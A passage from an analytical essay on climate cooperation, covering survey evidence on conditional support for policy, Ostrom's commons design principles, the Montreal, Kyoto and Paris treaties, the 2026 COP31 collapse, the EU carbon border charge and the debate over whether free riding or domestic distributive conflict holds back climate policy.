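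Aklin and colleagues' results also qualify Tingley and Tomz's. When the foreign country pledged less than a participant wanted, the participant's own target fell a little, so foreign inaction may do some harm. The two experiments used different questions, and Aklin and colleagues' participants saw a single named country with a precise figure, which they may have taken as a hint about what is reasonable.

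In another of their experiments, participants chose between possible pledges for their own country. They generally preferred unconditional cuts up to 30%, the amount the survey described as necessary to keep the planet safe. For larger cuts, they preferred to make the final part conditional. This suggests that people are willing to do what they see as their country's share without waiting for other countries, but don't want to make up for those that do less.

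People may still prefer that others take part. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compare possible treaties. Support was higher for treaties that cost less, included more countries, shared the costs fairly and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. A person can prefer a treaty with 160 members to one with 20 and still want their country to act if there is no treaty. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer report this combination in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, which surveyed about 6,000 people in China and the United States. Respondents cared a good deal about what other countries contribute but were unlikely to turn against the agreement if others failed to meet their commitments.

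Citizens also seem to favour penalties that Nordhaus's climate club would need. Tingley and Tomz found substantial support for economic sanctions against polluting countries, especially those that break a treaty. These survey results don't show how governments behave, because ministers also listen to industries that compete with foreign firms.

### An app its users would pay to get rid of

An experiment on social media shows that what people buy can also be a misleading guide to what they want. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while the other students kept theirs. They then asked what it would be worth to the students if everyone, including themselves, deactivated at once. The students' answers could affect how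 much they were paid.

| Average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to receive to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |

The usual way to value a product is to ask how much its users would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $5,900 to 100 students over the four weeks. Yet the same students would together pay $2,800 to have it disappear. Quitting alone is worse than quitting together by $87 per student, because a student who quits alone misses out on what the others share and discuss. People who never joined miss out too. Bursztyn and colleagues concluded that both apps leave students worse off on the whole once these losses are counted.

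The students face a social dilemma if a student would go back to the app after all the others had left, and a coordination game if not. These two prices do not show which it is. In a social dilemma, an agreement to quit would need enforcing, while in a coordination game, getting everyone to leave on the same day might be enough.

The experiment covered two apps and one age group, so it isn't direct evidence about cars or flights. But it does make it seem less fair to accuse people of hypocrisy for wanting to restrict things they use. A student can use TikTok every day and vote to ban it without being a hypocrite, and so can someone who drives to work and supports a tax on petrol.

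### Does personal action use up support for policy?

Displacement could happen in two ways. A person who has insulated her loft may feel that she has done her share, and a voter who hears about an easy remedy may decide that a painful one isn't needed.

Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked some of them, chosen at random, to tick off the energy-saving steps they had taken since the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They were then less likely than the rest to support a higher carbon tax, and the drop was larger among people who had ticked more steps. In six experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), one with people involved in policymaking, participants were less likely to back a carbon tax if they could also choose to make green electricity the default for households. The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and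 played down the cost of the tax.

Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy*, found a similar effect after prompting people to think about cheap ways to cut emissions on the farm.

Other researchers have looked for displacement and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, had 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rate ten climate measures. For some participants, eight of the ten were personal, such as lifestyle changes, and for others eight were government measures. A second experiment, with 624 Australian adults, showed one group only personal measures and another only government measures, and gave a third a science quiz instead. In both countries, support for government policy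 was the same whichever list people saw, and participants held governments more responsible than individuals.

The experiments were small, however. The larger one had about 200 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.27 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest displacement effect. Werfel's sample was large enough to detect a far smaller effect.

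The tasks also differed. Hagmann and colleagues offered a weak measure and a strong one as answers to the same problem, which invites people to treat the weak one as a substitute. Ghasemi's participants rated measures one at a time. Displacement therefore seems most likely when somebody presents a small step as an alternative to a tax. It may also depend on how people interpret their own actions. In a 2021 experiment that Ghasemi and colleagues cite, recalling past green actions made people less supportive of a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, if they also thought about how those actions reflected their values.

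All these experiments measure opinions minutes after a prompt. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* analyses a survey that followed 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024, which is a better guide to ordinary life. According to UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026), people who recycled, cycled to work or ate less meat were no less likely to support wider climate action, but these habits did not lead them into it either. The result is evidence against the critics of green living, and also against the hope, shared by Brownstein, Madva and Kelly, that personal choices often lead to activism.

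### Practising what one preaches

Private conduct can still affect other people's support. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign for rooftop solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than organisers who had not. The organisers who installed panels may have been keener and therefore better at recruiting, but the researchers found the same pattern in randomised survey experiments. People took the organiser's own panels as evidence that the organiser believed in them.

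Buying solar panels is different from backing a law. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2019) came closer to measuring support for policy, in survey experiments where people read about a climate researcher who recommended particular measures. Participants supported the measures more if the researcher had a small carbon footprint. So an advocate who never flies may win some votes for a tax on flying, as well as saving fuel. But winning votes this way requires an audience, and voters don't see how most people travel.

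### The carbon footprint as a company message

Even if personal action does not reliably weaken support for policy, companies' motives for promoting it are a separate question. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2021) compared 180 documents on climate change from ExxonMobil, including scientific papers, internal memos and paid articles in *The New York Times*. The paid articles emphasized consumers' demand for energy, which made climate change look like the result of the public's choices. Supran and Oreskes likened this to the tobacco industry's habit of blaming smokers. BP conveyed a similar message by promoting the personal carbon footprint.

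This is good evidence about what the companies wanted the public to think, but it does not show that the public came to think it. Supran and Oreskes studied the messages but not their effect on readers, and companies also pay for advertising that fails. The experiments above do not settle the matter either, because a list of eight measures cannot reproduce decades of advertising. The Iranians and Australians in Ghasemi's study still put most of the responsibility on governments, which suggests that any such campaign has not worked completely.

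### What stated support predicts

Surveys are better at showing who will act than how many people will. People who say they would pay give more than those who say they wouldn't, but in Tiede's experiment the number who donated was only about a ninth of what the stated willingness implied. A climate fund planned around the 69% in the global survey would probably collect far less than expected.

The wording of a question also matters. In one poll, 73% of Germans thought a tax on aviation fuel was a rather good idea, but when Barnfield and colleagues asked whether the government should impose one, about 60% agreed. Support was lower still for measures that would cost people more directly: 41% wanted a carbon tax on all goods and services, and 28% wanted to ban sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030. A general wish for the government to do more is a poor guide to support for any particular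 law.

A campaign can change public opinion after a poll is taken. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, although surveys had suggested majority support for such measures. Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor estimated that the campaigns lowered support by about 20 percentage points, with higher energy prices the main worry. The economist Adrien Fabre told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that polls are rarely wrong by more than 5%, which may be true of opinion on the day of the poll.

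Experience with a policy can increase support for it, as it did with Stockholm's congestion charge. About a third of residents supported the charge before the trial, and about two thirds did five years later.

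## Case studies: shared resources, treaties and the test for free riding

Surveys and laboratory games measure cooperation when little is at stake, but villagers who share a pasture and governments that negotiate treaties have far more to lose. Some villages have kept records of their rules for centuries.

### A pasture that did not collapse

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Families there own their own grain fields, vineyards and hay meadows, but share the forests and the high summer pasture. In 1483 the residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field in the village gained no right to use the pasture.

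Under a rule from 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the mountain pasture in summer than he could feed over the winter. The size of a family's summer herd therefore depended on how much hay the family could store, which neighbours could see. The villagers drove their cows up together, and an official counted them immediately. He could fine anyone who broke the rule and keep half the fine. Ostrom reports that the village avoided overgrazing for at least five centuries.

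Suppose an extra cow is worth 100 francs to its owner over the summer, the fine is 150 francs, and the official catches nine cheats in ten. A cheat then pays 135 francs in fines on average, which is more than the cow is worth. The official earns 75 francs from each cheat he catches, so he has a reason to look for them even if he doesn't care about the pasture. This greatly reduces second-order free riding, because the person who enforces the rule is paid for work that benefits everyone else.

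Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, Törbel's farmers made their own rules for their common pasture. Their success refutes the simplest form of the argument for institutions, that people who share a resource cannot avoid overusing it unless a state or a private owner takes over. But it does not show that good conduct is enough, because the farmers did not trust one another's consciences and relied on a system close to what Hardin called mutual coercion.

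Ostrom compared such successes with failures and found eight features that the long-lasting systems tended to share. She called them design principles.

| Design principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Outsiders who bought land in Törbel got no grazing rights |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Törbel tied each herd to the family's winter hay |
| Users can help to change the rules | Törbel's citizens voted on theirs |
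| Monitors who answer to the users, or are users | Törbel's official counted the cows |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Japanese villages fined people who cut wood or grass out of season, and fined repeat offenders more |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Farmers who share irrigation water in Valencia, Spain, take quarrels to a weekly water court |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Turkish law gave fishing cooperatives some authority over local arrangements |
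| In larger systems, small groups inside bigger ones | Nine irrigation societies in the Philippines formed a federation |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles generally well supported. But communities that adopt good rules may already have had more trust or better leaders, so this evidence cannot prove that the rules caused the success. Ostrom also found failures, such as at Bodrum in Turkey, where operators of small boats, trawlers and tourist charters competed for the same fish and never agreed on limits.

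### From villages to the atmosphere

Each of Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people in one country who depended heavily on the resource. Climate change differs in ways that matter to her design principles. No group can exclude outsiders from the atmosphere. Emitters and the people they harm may live on different continents or in different centuries, so the victims cannot return a favour or punish a cheat. Ministers negotiate for millions of citizens whose interests they may not share. A fisher can see the catch shrinking, but a voter needs scientists to explain that the air holds too much carbon dioxide.

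In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four co-authors listed reasons why local lessons may not carry over to global problems. They wrote that villages can learn from one another's mistakes, but there is only one planet to experiment on. They also noted that treaties generally require each country's consent, so a few countries can hold out for special privileges.

Elinor Ostrom later proposed a polycentric system for dealing with climate change, with many overlapping centres of decision that act partly on their own. In papers published in 2009 and 2010, she objected to treating the climate only as a global public good. A household that insulates its loft pays less for heating, and a city that replaces diesel buses gets cleaner air. Such benefits give people a reason to act before any treaty exists, and they can learn what works and build trust through dozens of local schemes.

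She also listed the weaknesses of this approach, including free riding and leakage, which happens when emissions move to places without a rule. Co-benefits can get a local scheme started, but they don't prevent leakage. For example, several north-eastern American states set up the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap on power-station emissions, without a national law. It lowered their emissions, but the economists Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that extra generation in neighbouring states cancelled about half of the cut.

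### Three treaties with different penalties

The Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement all deal with gases that mix throughout the atmosphere, but they differ greatly in how they treat countries that don't join and members that don't meet their commitments.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cuts | The treaty, with extra time for poorer countries | The treaty, for industrial countries only | Each country, for itself |
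| Cost of staying out | Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders | None | None |
| Cost of missing a target | Possible loss of treaty benefits, including trade rights | A deeper cut in the next period | None, apart from reporting and review |
| Membership | Every country | The United States never ratified; Canada left | Nearly every country; the United States has left twice |

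The Montreal Protocol has been by far the most successful of these treaties. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Barrett credits part of this success to the treaty's trade limits, described earlier. Since the early 1990s, rich countries have also paid into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol addressed an unusually easy problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits even if no other country did the same, at a cost of about $21 billion, so the United States had no reason to free-ride. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them soon had substitutes to sell. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that trade penalties work than is often assumed, though the penalties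 probably helped to bring in countries with less at stake.

The Montreal Protocol's record also shows how monitoring can improve. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling. The source could not be identified from a global average, but measurements from nearby stations in South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40–60% of the rise came from eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell again in 2019.

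Kyoto's members promised cuts averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. Canada was on track to far exceed its emissions limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011. The threat of a deeper required cut in the next period did not deter it, because it could leave without penalty.

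Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol had complied, nine of them only by buying credits from abroad. Much of the overall cut came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which had nothing to do with the treaty. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared countries with and without targets and found that Kyoto lowered emissions within committed countries by about 7%. It did not lower the emissions caused by what their people consumed, because imports made up the difference.

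The Paris Agreement gave up binding targets so that nearly every country would join. Countries must submit a pledge every five years but have no legal duty to achieve it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that most countries submitted their third round of pledges late, that some had submitted none, and that the pledges together fell short of the agreement's goals. The UN Environment Programme estimated that year that warming this century would be 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies. Its estimates before the agreement were well over 3°C, but some of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed.

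### The talks in Antalya

Countries in the UN climate talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. COP31, the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, almost 50 hours late, without its main political text, the Antalya Pact. It was the first UN climate conference since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without a final agreement, according to *17年来首次！COP31无果而终* (Qian, 2026).

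One account blames the oil exporters. Countries had agreed in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but the draft pact did not mention them. Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Saudi Arabia led the resistance to including them and promoted carbon capture instead. A regional war had damaged its economy, and oil had supplied 52% of its government's income in the first nine months of the year. The United States, which had been cancelling its climate policies, sent no delegation. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said that oil states had hijacked the conference.

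The other account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), blames the EU and its allies. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. They report that many of those countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weak terms on money, and that the EU brought it down by insisting on a reference to fossil fuels. Their version of the closed meetings rests on unnamed sources. The African Group of 54 countries could accept the texts, but objected that the pact promised to triple funding for adaptation by 2035 without a baseline or a sum. Negotiators had already dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

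Accounts differ even on how many countries objected. *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) puts the number at more than 90. Jen Iris Allan, who watched the final session, names the EU, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands, and mentions a few others, in the COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026). She adds that reporters had mistaken about 130 signatures on an earlier letter for 130 countries ready to block the pact. Part of the gap may come from counting the EU's 27 members separately.

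The oil states would not accept a text that named fossil fuels, and the EU would not accept one that left them out. Under a consensus rule, the talks would not have collapsed without both refusals, so each side can truthfully blame the other.

Saudi Arabia loses when other countries burn less oil, so it had a reason to oppose their cuts as well as its own and was not simply free riding. The quarrel over money looks more like free riding, since each rich country would prefer the others to pay, but it is also about what rich countries owe for past emissions.

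The collapse did not cancel countries' earlier promises. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference still adopted many lesser decisions, and that about 80 countries signed a separate goal of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. Willing countries can act together outside the consensus rule, although the signatories face no penalty for missing this goal.

### The EU's charge at the border

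Some trade rules do not need everyone's agreement. On 1 January 2026 the EU began to apply its carbon border adjustment mechanism, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. According to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), it covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, at a price that follows the EU's carbon market. Certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027.

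The EU's carbon charge on imports starts low because European factories still get some of their allowances free. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European steelmaker would get free allowances for 1.4 tonnes, and an allowance costs €75. In 2026 the EU deducts 97.5% of those free allowances from what the importer owes, so the importer pays for 0.635 tonnes, or about €48. By 2034, when the free allowances are due to end, the importer would pay for all 2 tonnes, or €150 at the same allowance price.

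If the exporting country has its own carbon price, the importer can deduct it. A price of €30 a tonne would raise €60 on that steel and reduce the importer's bill in 2034 from €150 to €90. The exporter pays the same overall, but its own government collects the €60 that would otherwise go to Europe. This gives governments a reason to tax carbon even without a treaty.

On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain from 1 January 2028 (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). A charge on steel but not on things made from steel encourages manufacturers to move abroad and export the finished goods to Europe, and the extension is meant to reduce that incentive. The deal also includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes, and still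 needs formal adoption.

Norway and Iceland are joining the border charge. They already belong to the EU's carbon market, so their decision is weak evidence that the charge can persuade outsiders. Britain plans its own version for 2027, but it also already had a carbon market.

The better evidence would come from countries that had no carbon price when the EU announced its plan. Brazil passed a law for a carbon market in 2024. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, did the same in 2025, and India is setting up a market. In 2025 China extended its national market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all on the EU's list. The timing suggests that the EU had some influence, but China had planned years earlier to add these industries, and governments can have several reasons for the same law. The new prices may also be too low to change much.

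The EU's carbon border charge falls well short of the climate club that Nordhaus proposed. It covers only emissions from making goods sold to the EU, so a country that exports little to Europe can ignore it. A country with some clean steelworks and some dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions. The EU also does not ask other countries to agree on a price.

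### What developing countries object to

Developing countries object that the charge is unfair. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives rich countries the duty to lead, but the charge puts the same price on steel from poor and rich countries. The revenue goes to Europe, and small exporters may struggle to pay for the measurements that prove their goods are clean. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the grievances that developing countries raised in Antalya, and IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that trade restrictions of this kind were already contested at the 2025 conference. Russia filed a complaint against the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and it is too early to tell whether that assumption will hold.

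Sending the revenue back to poor exporters would answer part of the objection and still give each factory a reason to cut, but it would not address the complaint that one group of countries set the rules for the rest.

The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, launched by China, Brazil and the EU in November 2025, takes a gentler approach and describes itself as voluntary. It aims to align national carbon markets and their methods of measuring emissions so that they can work together. The coalition met in Wuhan in September 2026 to discuss its work plan to 2030. The research organisation WRI (2026) attended as an observer and called for more developing countries to take part. Indonesia and South Korea joined in Antalya, bringing the coalition to 13 members and 34 observers (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*). China leads its technical work, Brazil its administration and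 the EU its relations with other bodies.

Members of the coalition do not have to set a minimum carbon price, and outsiders face no penalty. Brazil's own market will not open until 2030, according to Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world’s carbon markets?*. The coalition therefore cannot stop free riding. It may still solve a coordination problem, because a shared way of counting emissions, like other technical standards, becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. It could also make Europe's border charge less contentious, because a country whose figures Europe accepts can more easily claim the deduction for its own carbon price.

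### Is free riding the main obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that free riding, the problem these treaties and charges address, may not be what holds climate policy back. They think distributive conflict within countries can explain the record on its own. A climate policy creates losers, such as coal companies, their workers and people who drive long distances, and winners, such as makers of wind turbines. In their account, governments act or stop acting depending on which group is stronger.

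| | If free riding is the main obstacle | If distributive conflict is |
|---|---|---|
| Why governments do too little | Most of the benefit goes to other countries | The losers at home are better organised than the winners |
| What changes policy | A treaty or penalty that makes cutting pay | A shift in power between groups at home |
| What happens when a large country quits | In the strongest version, others do less | Little, unless it strengthens one side at home |
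| The best remedy | Enforceable agreements | Compensation for the losers, and new industries that gain |

After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the EU and Japan still ratified it in 2002, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Similarly, no other government left the Paris Agreement when the United States announced its first withdrawal in 2017. Finland, Sweden and Norway taxed carbon in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. Australia, by contrast, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014 after an election, although other countries were doing much the same as before.

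Aklin and Mildenberger also claim, more cautiously, that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. A government that does little because coal companies are powerful looks much like one that does little because it hopes others will act.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg (2023) replied in the same journal, *Global Environmental Politics*, that evidence of this kind does not refute free riding. The standard theory does not predict that countries will copy one another. In Barrett's example with 200 countries, whatever the rest do, each is better off not cutting emissions, so one country's exit should not affect the others. In the earlier model of charity, nine people give $10 each, and if one stops, the other eight raise their gifts to $11.11 each. Free-riding theory is therefore consistent with governments carrying on after 2001. Its main prediction is that the level of effort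 should fall short of what would be best for the world.

This objection succeeds against the strongest form of Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, but it strengthens their more cautious claim. If the theory is consistent with almost any response to other countries, then decades of weak policy are not good evidence for free riding either. Aklin and Mildenberger had already made that point in 2020, when they complained that the theory's influence was out of proportion to its support.

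Later tests have mostly concerned voters. The survey experiments described earlier, including one by Aklin and Mildenberger with Mark Buntaine, found that most people's support does not depend on what other countries do. But in 2022 Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found that people backed costly climate measures more when other countries shared the effort. Comparisons between governments also point to domestic politics. Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Standal Bøyum found in 2020 that democracies had made more ambitious Paris pledges than other countries, and that countries with large coal revenues had made weaker ones. The coal result is also consistent with free riding, because cutting emissions costs coal producers more and a free rider would take that cost into account too.

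### Evidence that could separate them

Evidence about whether a country follows its own interest would be a more useful test for free riding than evidence about whether it follows its neighbours. A free rider still makes the emissions cuts whose domestic benefits exceed their costs, so free riding cannot explain why many countries do less than that. The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 on selling fossil fuels below the cost of supplying them. Ending these subsidies would save public money and make local air cleaner, so a government pursuing only its national interest would usually end them. The usual obstacle is anger from people who would pay more for fuel, which is a distributive conflict.

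Some governments also do more than a free rider would. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. If the EU suffers a sixth of that, roughly its share of the world economy, a purely selfish EU would set a carbon price of about $32. EU emissions allowances mostly cost between €60 and €80 in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the EU's share of the damage may differ from its share of output and its carbon market covers only some of its emissions, but the gap suggests that European voters or politicians care about something besides Europe's own share of the harm.

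Neither finding rules out free riding. A country could end its subsidies, compensate its coal miners and set a carbon price equal to the damage its emissions do at home, and that price would still be far below the damage they do worldwide. Distributive conflict may explain why many countries have not gone that far, but free riding would become the main obstacle for those that do.

The border charge could provide a sharper test over the next few years. Its effect on a country depends on how much steel, cement or aluminium it sells to Europe. If free riding is the main obstacle, the most exposed governments should introduce carbon prices whichever party is in power, because the charge has changed what their country gains from doing so. If distributive conflict matters more, equally exposed countries should respond differently, depending on whether their exporters have more political influence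 than industries that sell only at home. Researchers would need to compare countries that had no carbon price before the EU announced the charge, and to check whether the new prices are high enough to affect emissions.
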